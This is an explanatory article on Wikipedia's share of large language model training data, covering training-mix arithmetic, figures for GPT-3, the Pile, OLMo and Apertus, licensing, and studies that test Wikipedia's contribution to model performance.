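# Wikipedia in the training data of large language models, and the Wikimedia Foundation's claims about it

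## What Wikipedia offers to developers of language models

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, has hosted it since 2003. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and developers were including Wikipedia in those collections years before ChatGPT existed. The Foundation argues that AI depends on Wikipedia, and that AI companies should credit it and pay for heavy use. Assessing that argument requires knowing how much of the training data is Wikipedia and what it contributes to training. The question of how much can have several correct answers for the same model, so some terms need defining first.

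### How a training mix works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of unstructured text. This text is called the training corpus. The model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. The process repeats trillions of times.

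Most training text comes from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, lists Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, as one of the main sources. Developers clean that archive and add smaller, more carefully chosen sources of computer code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. The training mix is the list of all these sources and the share of training that comes from each. A source's share of training is its sampling weight, which the developer can set higher or lower than the source's share of the available text.

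An invented example with round numbers shows the difference. Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of text, 990 billion from web pages and 10 billion from an encyclopedia, and can afford to train on 1,000 billion tokens. If the program draws text in proportion to size, the model sees everything once and the encyclopedia gets 1% of the training. But the developer thinks the encyclopedia is better than the average web page and raises its sampling weight to 3%. Now 30 billion tokens have to come from a source that holds only 10 billion, so the model goes through it three times. Each full pass is an epoch, and in general:

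epochs = sampling weight × tokens trained on ÷ tokens in the source

In this example, training makes 0.03 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 3 passes over the encyclopedia. Giving a source more weight than its share of the available text is called upweighting. The drawbacks here are that 20 billion tokens of web text go unused and that the second and third passes over the encyclopedia contain nothing new.

In building *The Pile*, a widely used open corpus, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) gave more weight to the sources they judged to be of higher quality and included English Wikipedia for three epochs. Developers can also change these weights during a training run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers increased the share of non-English text partway through, gave more weight to mathematics, and cut back on material they had come to consider poor.

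Developers often make the biggest change to the training mix in the last stage of pretraining, called the cooldown, annealing or mid-training. In this stage they also reduce towards zero the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the model's internal numbers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models together with their data, restarted training on new mixtures after the main run while lowering the learning rate in a straight line. The new data was smaller in volume and higher in quality, and it targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), it included Wikipedia, unchanged from the main run. For the institute's next model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), this stage used 100 billion tokens.

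Suppose the developer in the example splits the run in the same way:

| Stage | Tokens trained on | Encyclopedia's sampling weight | Tokens from the encyclopedia | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stage | 900 billion | 2% | 18 billion | 1.8 |
| Cooldown | 100 billion | 12% | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| Whole run | 1,000 billion | 3% | 30 billion | 3.0 |

Wikipedia makes up 1% of the available text, 3% of the text used in training and 12% of the text used in the cooldown. All three figures are accurate, so a writer can make Wikipedia look negligible or important by choosing which one to quote.

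These percentages don't measure what the text does for the model. In *MegaWika 2*, three Johns Hopkins researchers, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025), offer one of the few direct suggestions. They write that in some recent recipes, Wikipedia's role in the final stage is to even out validation loss (the model's error in predicting text held back from training) across parts of the corpus. They cite the Allen Institute's work for this and did not test it themselves.

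### How much text there is, and on what terms

In November 2026 the English edition had about 7.27 million articles, and all editions together had nearly 69 million, in more than 340 languages. But article counts make some editions look more substantial than they are. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-most articles of any language, which *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, attributes to pages created by an automated program called Lsjbot. Those pages are thin. *FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025), a cleaned copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, keeps 5.6 million Cebuano pages and 6.6 million English ones, but the Cebuano files take up only an eighth as much space as the English files.

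The Foundation has published complete snapshots of Wikipedia, known as dumps, since at least 2005, and anyone can download them for free. Barham and colleagues put the current pace at two a month. The dumps are in wikitext, the markup language in which editors write, which is full of formatting codes and templates that insert text from elsewhere. Developers have to strip these out, and they do it in different ways. Penedo notes that the standard copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lacks all tables and mathematics. In *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, complains that most corpus builders flatten articles into prose and lose the tables, fact boxes and references. It offers a free, already parsed copy of the English and French editions instead. Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) had earlier put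 a version on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning practitioners, as an alternative to scraping. Many operators still scrape the site. Stanford HAI's *Wikimedia* (2026), the notice for a talk by the service's head of product, attributes a rise in incidents on the Foundation's servers to the growth of language models.

English Wikipedia contains a few billion tokens, but a more precise figure depends on the snapshot and the cleaning method. The Allen Institute's *OLMo* (2024) lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, from 6.2 million documents and 16.2 gigabytes of text. The Pile's copy of English Wikipedia has about 6 million documents, judging from its total size and average document length, but comes to less than 7 gigabytes, less than half as much text. Seets and colleagues give over 5 billion words for the English edition in December 2025, which should make more than 5 billion tokens. Some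 of the difference from OLMo's 3.7 billion is growth since the earlier snapshot, and cleaning presumably accounts for much of the rest. Barham and colleagues give only a rough size for multilingual Wikipedia corpora, billions or tens of billions of tokens.

At a few billion tokens, Wikipedia was once large enough to supply most of a model's training text. *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020) reports that Google's BERT, released in 2018 and regarded by many people as the first modern large language model, was trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 0.8 billion words of books. Wikipedia was therefore about three quarters of the text, and according to *BERT* (2018) the model went through the whole corpus roughly 40 times. Since then, corpora have grown about a thousandfold, to trillions of tokens, while Wikipedia has grown far less. By size alone, the English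 edition would now be roughly a tenth of a percent of a large corpus.

Wikipedia's text is available under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone may copy it, adapt it and sell the result, provided that they credit the source and release adaptations under the same terms. This appeals to developers who worry about copyright. Kandpal and colleagues built an eight-terabyte corpus entirely from openly licensed and public-domain text, and they included the English-language dumps because they count this licence as open. KL3M, a corpus with a similar purpose, excludes share-alike text, and Kandpal and colleagues observe that it therefore consists almost exclusively of government documents.

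Anyone who republishes Wikipedia's articles can easily meet the licence's credit condition. Penedo's copy, for instance, carries the same licence and credits Wikipedia's contributors. The condition is much harder to meet for a trained model, because nobody can yet reliably trace an output to the training text behind it. Kandpal and colleagues describe such tracing as an active area of research. They also concede that a rights holder who chose an open licence may not have had language models in mind.

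### Why developers say they want it

Developers' own explanations for using Wikipedia are short. Gao and colleagues give two sentences in their description of the Pile, calling Wikipedia "a standard source of high-quality text for language modeling" and adding that it is clean, expository prose that covers many domains. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024), a review of datasets made from the Wikimedia Foundation's projects, gives a longer explanation. It describes Wikipedia text as high-quality, "well-written" and generally long-form, which gives a model a lot of context to learn from. Johnson and Redi worked for the Foundation at the time, and Kaffee worked for Hugging Face.

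For "well-written", Johnson and colleagues cite Wikipedia's own Manual of Style, which tells editors how to write. For the description as a whole they cite the Pile, where Gao and colleagues assert the text's quality without testing it. The judgement may well be right, since editors work under rules that demand neutrality and citations, and very few web pages go through anything similar. But people in the field shared this opinion before it was a finding, and one of the two main statements of it comes from an organisation with an interest in the answer.

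Length is the weakest of the reasons. In the Pile, the average English Wikipedia document is 1.11 kibibytes long, or under 200 words. That is the shortest average of the corpus's 22 sources, shorter than the Enron emails and about a quarter of the length of an ordinary web page there. Cleaning may explain some of this, since the Pew figures work out to roughly 700 words an article, but even that is not long. Wikipedia has long articles, but a developer who wants long documents in bulk would do better with books, which average hundreds of kibibytes in the Pile, or scientific papers, which average tens.

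Developers also use Wikipedia partly out of convenience and habit. *OLMo* chose sources for its corpus that are publicly accessible and commonly used to train other large models. Wikipedia easily meets both criteria, but the second is circular because it favors sources that are already widely used. Barham and colleagues describe Wikipedia as a high-quality backbone of the ordinary-language text in "all known LLM pretraining curricula". The word "known" matters because, as Barolo notes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose the size of a corpus or its main sources but keep the detailed composition private.

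Johnson and colleagues stress that Wikipedia has over 300 language editions and that the tools for turning a dump into training text mostly work for any of them, which makes it a ready source for languages with little else online. But the supply of text in these languages is more uneven than the number of editions suggests. Penedo found that small editions often contain a good deal of English copied from the English Wikipedia, and had to filter it out.

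### Training and retrieval

Wikipedia can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through retrieval. In retrieval, the system looks up pages relevant to a user's question and adds their text to the model's input, without changing the model's internal numbers. The system can then show the user a link because it has a record of which pages it fetched, whereas text from pretraining leaves no such record.

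OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its training data stopped at the end of September 2024, as Barolo notes. If GPT-5 gave an accurate account of a Wikipedia article from the spring of 2025 and cited it, it must have retrieved the article. But it could answer a question about the French Revolution from what it had learned in training, partly from Wikipedia, without giving a link.

A count of how often chatbots cite Wikipedia measures retrieval, not how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. A developer could leave Wikipedia out of training and still have a chatbot that often links to it, or could train a model on it for 40 epochs, as BERT's developers did, and end up with one that never links to it. Seets and colleagues mention Wikipedia's place among the top sources in Google's search results and its use in training as separate facts.

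The Foundation makes much the same distinction in its own sales material. Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers that a snapshot "is usually fine" for pretraining, but that anything that answers users' questions needs up-to-date information. The snapshot is a free download. The service charges for high volume and a live stream of edits, and developers need the live stream mainly for retrieval.

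## How to count Wikipedia's share of a training corpus

Counting starts from a published training mix, usually a table in a model's technical report. There are four steps:

1. Divide Wikipedia's tokens by the tokens in all the sources together. This gives its share of the available text.
2. Look up its sampling weight.
3. Divide the sampling weight by the share of the available text. This gives the upweighting factor. A factor of 1 means the developer drew on Wikipedia in proportion to its size, and a factor of 5 means five times as heavily.
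4. Look for further copies of Wikipedia among the web pages, which the table counts as web text.

The arithmetic takes a few minutes. The search for further copies rarely gives an exact answer.

### GPT-3 and the Pile

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a good model to practise on because its developers published a full table of its training sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the five sources from which they drew 300 billion tokens of training text. The token counts, sampling weights and published epochs below come from that paper, and the other columns are calculated by division.

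| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Sampling weight | Upweighting | Epochs, published | Epochs, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
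| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Wikipedia supplied 0.6% of the text available for GPT-3 but 3% of the training text, or about 9 billion tokens, which means OpenAI upweighted it fivefold. Brown and colleagues deliberately sampled the datasets they considered better more often, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" (learning particular texts too closely) as a result. They upweighted the Reddit-linked pages even more, nearly sixfold, and those pages supplied seven times as much of the training text as Wikipedia did.

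The last two columns disagree in two rows. Rounding could explain the gap for Wikipedia, since a weight of "3%" might be 3.4%, but not the gap for WebText2, because no values that round to 22% and 19 billion give 2.9 epochs. Swapping the two published epoch figures makes every row fit, so the table may have them the wrong way round. Either way, training made about three passes over Wikipedia.

The upweighting factor also depends on whether the available text is counted before or after filtering. Filtering reduced the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Measured against the unfiltered crawl, Wikipedia would be at most about 0.01% of the available text, and the same 3% weight would look like upweighting by a factor of several hundred. All factors in this section follow the usual convention of counting text after filtering.

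Including Wikipedia for three epochs does not necessarily triple its share of a corpus. In the Pile, which Gao and colleagues measure in bytes instead of tokens, English Wikipedia is 6.38 of 825.18 gibibytes before repetition, or 0.8%. Three epochs only double its share, to a weight of 1.53%, because Gao and colleagues also repeated most of the other sources, so the average byte appears about one and a half times. Wikipedia has the highest epoch count of all 22 sources but ranks only 13th by weight, just behind film and television subtitles. Without any repetition it would have ranked 14th.

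Those three epochs also apply only to a full pass over the Pile. A developer who trains on half of the Pile makes one and a half passes over Wikipedia.

Other developers of the period chose similar weights. DeepMind set Wikipedia's share of training at 2% for its Gopher model in 2021. Meta set it at 4.5% for the first LLaMA in 2023, using Wikipedia in 20 languages.

### Recent open models

Wikipedia's share of a recent mix depends heavily on the size of the mix. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on small models with a mix of about 60 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia's 3.62 billion make up 6.0%. *Olmo 3* lists almost the same amount, 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, but they make up 0.04% of its pool because the pool is more than 150 times larger, at 9.31 trillion tokens.

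A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more passes over the text. The largest model in the small-scale experiments trained on 50 billion tokens in total, including 0.8 of a pass over Wikipedia. Olmo 3's main run used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 2.51 billion came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, or 0.7 of a pass. The two models had nearly the same exposure to Wikipedia, even though its share of their training data differed by a factor of about 150.

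Olmo 3's upweighting factor for Wikipedia is about 1, and more than a third of the encyclopedia's documents were not used in the training run. The Allen Institute upweighted mathematical web pages sevenfold and GitHub code almost fivefold, similar to the boost Wikipedia got in GPT-3.

The institute's developers chose these weights by training many very small models on different mixes and predicting from the results which mix would score best. They capped the repetition of any one source at roughly four to seven times, so in principle the search could have raised Wikipedia's weight several times over. But each small model trained on only 3 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia, at 0.04%, made up about a million. That is probably too little text to make a detectable difference to the scores. The developers' own rule is to keep valuable but small sources for midtraining, since they may have no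 effect in the main run.

Wikipedia made up a larger share of the midtraining data than of the main run for OLMo 2, the institute's previous model. It was about 0.1% of the text in the main run. *OLMo-Detect* gives its share of the three midtraining mixes, of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, as 7.11%, 3.57% and 4.86%. The 300-billion-token mix contains the most Wikipedia text, about 14.6 billion tokens, or four passes through the Wikipedia data, even though the 50-billion-token mix has the highest percentage. The two smaller mixes each contain about 3.6 billion tokens, or one pass.

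Olmo 3's developers dropped the plain Wikipedia articles from midtraining. Instead, 3.0% of that stage is reading-comprehension material that another language model, Qwen2.5, generated from Wikipedia passages. The pool of this generated text holds 4.22 billion tokens, more than the encyclopedia files it supplements. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's midtraining is either zero or 3%, depending on whether the generated text counts, and anyone quoting a figure should state which definition they are using.

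Apertus is an open model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in five stages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, list a cleaned, multilingual Wikipedia of 33 billion tokens only in the fifth stage, the cooldown. They give the size of each source but no sampling weights, so the count needs an assumption:

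- The sources in the last stage add up to 2,978 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia is 1.1%.
- According to the appendix, the larger model entered this stage after 13.43 trillion tokens, which leaves about 1.57 trillion.
- If the program drew on each source in proportion to its size, it took about 17 billion tokens from Wikipedia. That is half a pass, and 0.1% of the whole run.

The appendix records where each stage began, but it doesn't establish whether sampling was proportional. The list is some evidence that it was, because it includes the task data three times and the best code twice, which suggests that the developers gave data extra weight by repeating it, and it includes Wikipedia once. They then trained the model to handle longer documents, partly on the same mixture, which would add roughly 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

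| Model | Wikipedia's sampling weight over the run | Tokens drawn from Wikipedia | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 9 billion | about 3 |
| Apertus, larger model (2025) | about 0.1% | about 17 billion, all languages | about 0.5 |
| Olmo 3, main run (2025) | 0.04% | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

Wikipedia's share of training tokens fell by a factor of about 70 from GPT-3 to Olmo 3, mostly because Olmo 3's training run was 20 times as long. The rest of the drop came from using fewer Wikipedia tokens, 2.5 billion instead of 9 billion. The developers of Apertus and OLMo 2 gave Wikipedia its largest share near the end of pretraining, and Olmo 3's developers used text generated from Wikipedia at that stage. These models come from only two development teams, so they don't establish what other developers do.

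Even a very detailed table of training data can include sources that were not used. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the data sources for Soofi S, a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens, with the size, number of epochs and resulting share of each. Some sources have an epoch count of zero because the developers considered them but left them out.

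The epoch counts also describe the full pool that the developers built, but the first phase of training used only about 20 trillion of its 23 trillion tokens, so a source listed at three epochs got about 2.6. In the cooldown, the category that combines academic text with wikis makes up 6.4% of the mix, so English Wikipedia text from that category can be at most 6.4% of the mix.

### Wikipedia inside the web data

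The count so far covers only files labelled as Wikipedia. Common Crawl also collects pages from Wikipedia's own site, but these are counted as web text in a training mix.

The best-known measurements come from C4, a corpus that Google filtered from a single month of Common Crawl. Jesse Dodge and colleagues ranked its websites in 2021, and the Washington Post did so again in 2023. Both put Wikipedia second, behind Google's patent search. By the Post's figures, Wikipedia still supplied only about 0.2% of the tokens, because the web has so many sites that even the second-largest is a very small part of the total. That share is around 0.3 billion tokens, a tenth or less of the English edition, so this crawl had captured only a small part of the encyclopedia.

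A count by web address also misses articles that other sites republish under Wikipedia's licence, because each copy counts towards the site that hosts it.

OpenAI removed Wikipedia's pages from the web data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and a model trained on the test material gets a misleadingly good score. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia again, and when testing the model, Brown and colleagues had to skip four Wikipedia-related tests from the GPT-2 work because the data contained those tests in full. GPT-2's exclusion was probably incomplete, since removing Wikipedia's own pages does not remove copies elsewhere.

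Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, makes the count harder still. Olmo 3's developers worked through their web pages in three steps:

1. They deleted exact copies, which removed 67% of the documents.
2. They grouped near-identical documents, such as the same text on two sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled one.
3. They cut passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

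If a crawler visits a Wikipedia article in March and a copy of it on another site in June, the second step keeps the June copy. Wikipedia's text is still in the corpus, but a count by domain no longer includes it in Wikipedia's share.

These steps also compare web pages with other web pages, so they wouldn't remove an article from the crawl just because the separate Wikipedia files contain it too. Olmo 3's Wikipedia files date from March 2023 and its crawl runs to the end of 2024, so the corpus could hold two versions of the same article. Brown and colleagues deduplicated across datasets as well as within them, which should have reduced this overlap in GPT-3's training data.

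After deduplicating, Olmo 3's developers scored the web pages for quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The Wikipedia text in the web crawl could therefore exceed the amount the table lists under Wikipedia. The upper limit is about 26 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the mix, which is ten times the listed amount. This assumes that the crawl contained the whole encyclopedia once and that every article was repeated the maximum number of times. The real figure is almost certainly lower, because no crawl is complete and not every article would score so well, but the listed 0.04% is best read as a minimum.

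Apertus has a similar complication. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took its English web text from several partly overlapping filtered versions of Common Crawl, and used different versions in different training stages. A Wikipedia page in that overlap could appear in the training data repeatedly, long before the stage in which Wikipedia is first listed by name.

### Where counting stops

Many developers publish too little to complete even the first step. Some report broad categories instead of sources. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the training mix by language and content at every stage, but groups encyclopedias with news and other articles under "Etc." Its percentages also describe the planned mix, but the first stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of roughly 8 trillion planned tokens.

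*Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens and attributes about 70% of it to data collections released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. A reader could search those collections for Wikipedia, but the developers state that their list of sources is not exhaustive, so up to 30% of the corpus would remain unexamined. Searching such a report for the word "Wikipedia" can also mislead. Motif 3's developers sampled Wikipedia in five languages to measure how compactly different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) encode it, which is not evidence about the training mix.

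Both reports are still more informative than most. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, developers commonly disclose only a total token count. OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's training mix in 2020 but now keeps its mixes private, as Anthropic and Google do.

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and the official template asks for the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Neither law requires developers to disclose sampling weights, so these disclosures can show that a developer used Wikipedia but not how many passes training made over it,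 whether half a pass or five.

Wikipedia's size can limit its likely share of a corpus even when the developer hasn't disclosed the mix. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and English Wikipedia has 5 billion, the developer would have to repeat Wikipedia 90 times to give it the 3% weight it had in GPT-3. With seven passes, the most that Olmo 3's developers would allow for any source, its share would be 0.2%. All the language editions together, 33 billion tokens by Apertus's count, would reach 1.5% with seven passes. Wikipedia could still make up a much larger share of the cooldown, because that stage is so short.

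## How to test what Wikipedia adds to a model

What Wikipedia adds to a model depends on what else the developer has collected, because other text may contain the same information. Wikipedia's share of the training text therefore doesn't determine how much the model learns from it. A model trained without Wikipedia would still learn the date of the French Revolution, which appears on many thousands of web pages, but it would probably never learn the length of a minor river if that appears only in a Wikipedia article.

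The most direct test is an ablation, in which a developer trains two models that differ only in whether the corpus includes Wikipedia, and compares their scores. The result depends on the developer's choice of tests, whether they remove copies of Wikipedia from other sites, and what text they use to replace it. Wikipedia will look more valuable if the replacement is patents than if it is good web pages. Two runs on the same data can also score slightly differently, so detecting the effect of a small source may take several runs of each version. Few organisations can afford that with a large model, and most of the evidence comes from small models or indirect methods.

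### Wikipedia as a reference for choosing web pages

Wikipedia can affect a model through text that isn't from Wikipedia at all. Developers use quality filters, programs that score web pages, to decide which ones to train on, and some of these filters learned from Wikipedia what a good page looks like. GPT-3's filter is an early example. Brown and colleagues describe it in an appendix, and it worked as follows:

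1. They collected examples of good text, including Wikipedia, books and WebText (pages linked from Reddit). For contrast, they took pages from the unfiltered Common Crawl.
2. A program split each document into words and converted them into a list of numbers.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two groups apart. It gives each word a weight and combines the weights into a score between 0 and 1, which is higher for pages that resemble the good examples.
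4. They scored the Common Crawl pages.
5. For each page, the program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 minus the score.

The random draw let a few low-scoring pages through. With the settings used, the chance of keeping a page with score *s* was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page that scored 1 was always kept, one that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance, and one that scored 0.5 had a less than 3% chance.

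Wikipedia was one of the references, though Brown and colleagues tuned the random draw to match WebText's scores. The filter judged pages by their words, so an inaccurate page in an encyclopedic style could score well. Brown and colleagues found that filtering reduced the model's prediction error on several other kinds of text, but that result is for the whole set of references and doesn't isolate Wikipedia's effect.

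Meta's developers used Wikipedia differently for the first LLaMA in 2023. They trained a filter to recognise web pages like those that Wikipedia articles cite, and discarded the rest. The filter therefore reflected editors' choice of sources rather than their prose. Llama 3's developers still used a filter of this kind in 2024, alongside others trained on quality ratings from an earlier Llama model.

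Other references have since done better than Wikipedia. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project to compare methods of preparing training data, tested several sets of good examples with models of 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model scored about 36 on the project's main measure with Wikipedia as the reference, and about 41 with a mixture of instruction-following examples and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. In 2025, Kandpal and colleagues adapted DCLM's filter to clean the web pages in the Common Pile, their corpus of openly licensed text.

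Some newer filters no longer need Wikipedia as a direct reference. Developers can instead have a language model grade pages for educational value, then train a filter on the grades. Hugging Face did this for FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that the developers of Apertus used in 2025. Wikipedia may still have some indirect influence, because the grader was a Llama 3 model, whose web data had passed through the filter for pages Wikipedia might cite.

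### Training on one source at a time

Researchers can also train a separate model on each source, which avoids having to choose what replaces Wikipedia's text when it is removed. Kandpal and colleagues did this to choose the training mix for the Common Pile. They trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each source large enough to supply them in fewer than four passes, and tested the models on common sense and general knowledge. The Wikimedia text holds about 14 billion tokens, so training went through it about twice.

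The resulting weights indicate which sources did well. Kandpal and colleagues set a maximum of six passes for a run of a trillion tokens and gave more passes to the sources whose models scored better. They also gave small, untested sources six passes, on the assumption that they were good. Judging by size, about 13 of the 30 sources were large enough to test, and only five of those got the maximum:

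- Wikimedia text
- scientific papers
- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites
- discussions on GitHub
- openly licensed web pages

Wikimedia text makes up 3.1% of the filtered corpus, but Kandpal and colleagues gave it 8.6% of the main training mix and 15.3% of the cooldown. They used only a quarter of the text from US patents, the largest source. The model trained on Wikimedia text had therefore presumably scored well.

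This is good evidence for Wikimedia text as a whole, but weaker evidence for Wikipedia's articles. The source also includes seven other English-language projects, such as Wiktionary and Wikisource, and the talk pages where editors discuss changes. It is 57 gigabytes, compared with 16 for OLMo's copy of Wikipedia, so most of it is probably not encyclopedia articles. A source can also do well on its own but add little to a mix that already contains the same information.

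Two larger runs from the same project come closer to testing how much Wikimedia text a mix needs. Both models had 7 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. One used the main mix throughout, with Wikimedia at 8.6%. The other started mostly on patents and old books, switched to the main mix, and spent the last third on a mix that was 25% Wikimedia. It trained on nearly 30% more Wikimedia text in total but averaged 53.5, compared with the first model's 53.8. It scored almost 5 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. But a third run, which used the main mix with smaller training batches, made up more than half of that difference, so chance could explain much of the gain. Many other sources changed along with Wikimedia, so the cause of any difference is hard to identify.

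### Removing Wikipedia from the mix

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, some on versions of the Pile with one kind of source left out, and compared them on question answering. Leaving out web pages or books hurt performance the most, and the researchers concluded that varied sources such as these deserve priority. But Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, far less than web pages and books do. Removing a large source can do more damage than removing a small one even if the small one helps more per token.

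Retraining a model for every source is expensive, so Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effects of chosen text from a model that was already trained. They used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 48 sets of text, including Wikipedia. Their method, machine unlearning, reverses training by adjusting the model to make the chosen text less probable. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they retrained it on samples of that text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the chosen text as poorly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it.

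The table shows some of their results. TyDi QA has questions in many languages, and RACE is a set of English reading exams for Chinese schools. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Original model | Without Wikipedia | Without books | Without GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 23.7 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
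| BoolQ | 70.7 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| RACE (middle school) | 40.4 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| HellaSwag | 74.0 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K | 16.5 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

Removing Wikipedia lowered the TyDi QA score more than any of the other 47 removals did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia may help a model connect languages, because its editions cover many of the same subjects. Mathematics and programming scores rose slightly without Wikipedia, though the rise on GSM8K amounts to about a dozen questions and could easily be chance. The researchers count Books and GitHub, but not Wikipedia, as high-impact sources, meaning that removing them caused an above-average decline in more than 70% of the abilities tested.

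Some of the results seem to be poor measures of what a source taught the model. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, yet unlearning GitHub reduced the score by almost twice as much as unlearning Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, the model scored 11.0 after unlearning Wikipedia and 1.0 after unlearning GitHub. Llama 2 probably didn't learn more encyclopedic facts from code than from an encyclopedia. More plausibly, unlearning damages a model in other ways, such as its ability to answer in the expected form.

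Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects by making a model unlearn only Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose fivefold on mathematics and barely changed on linguistics, but it nearly doubled on physics. Some of the increase on physics may be because physics depends on mathematics, and some may be unintended damage. Either way, a model that has unlearned Wikipedia is different from one that never saw it, because the latter would have been trained on other text instead.

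### Web pages without curated sources

The best evidence against Wikipedia's importance comes from models trained on web pages alone. RefinedWeb, the 2023 web corpus used to train the Falcon models, excludes Wikipedia's site and other well-known curated sources. Models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of it matched or beat models trained on curated corpora such as the Pile. A developer could evidently build a model that was competitive at the time without Wikipedia's own pages, although the corpus could still include copies of articles from other sites.

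DCLM tested the effect of adding curated sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, to several web corpora. Scores rose by a point or two for the weaker corpora and fell by about a point for DCLM's best one. This suggests that curated text helps most when the web pages are poorly filtered. But the researchers added the sources as a group, so the result doesn't show whether Wikipedia itself helped or hurt.

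Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, compared whole training mixes using the parts of the Pile without known copyright problems. They trained models on 25 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests:

| Training mix | Average score |
|---|---|
| The Pile's own weights | 45.1 |
| Web pages only | 46.8 |
| Mix chosen by RegMix | 47.3 |

A model trained only on web pages scored 1.7 points higher than one trained on the Pile, a mix of sources that Gao and colleagues chose by hand. This gain can't be credited to dropping Wikipedia, which was only about 2% of the Pile. Web pages were about 24%, and the web-only model was also trained without the Pile's computer code, patents, court opinions and medical papers.

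RegMix chooses a mix of training data much as Olmo 3's developers did, from the results of many very small models. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with a million parameters each and picked the mix with the lowest predicted error on held-out web pages. A search for low error on web pages will tend to favor web pages, so it isn't a neutral test of Wikipedia's value.

They chose that target because they had compared the error on each kind of text with the test scores across 64 models of a billion parameters. They expected the error on Wikipedia to be the best guide to the scores, but the error on web pages was better. The abstract says that web corpora had the strongest correlation with performance, "rather than data perceived as high-quality like Wikipedia". This correlation is about which text is best for measuring a model. A reader could easily take it to mean that training on Wikipedia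 helps less, but it doesn't directly test which text is best for training.

A corpus made only of web pages can also contain Wikipedia. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues divided FineWeb, a large web corpus, by website and picked 100 sites with enough text, including the English Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on different corpora. Training on FineWeb gave an average score of 43.7, compared with 40.8 for their own mix, which was 8.6% Wikimedia text. Because FineWeb includes Wikipedia pages, though not as separate files, this result doesn't show that models do better without Wikipedia.

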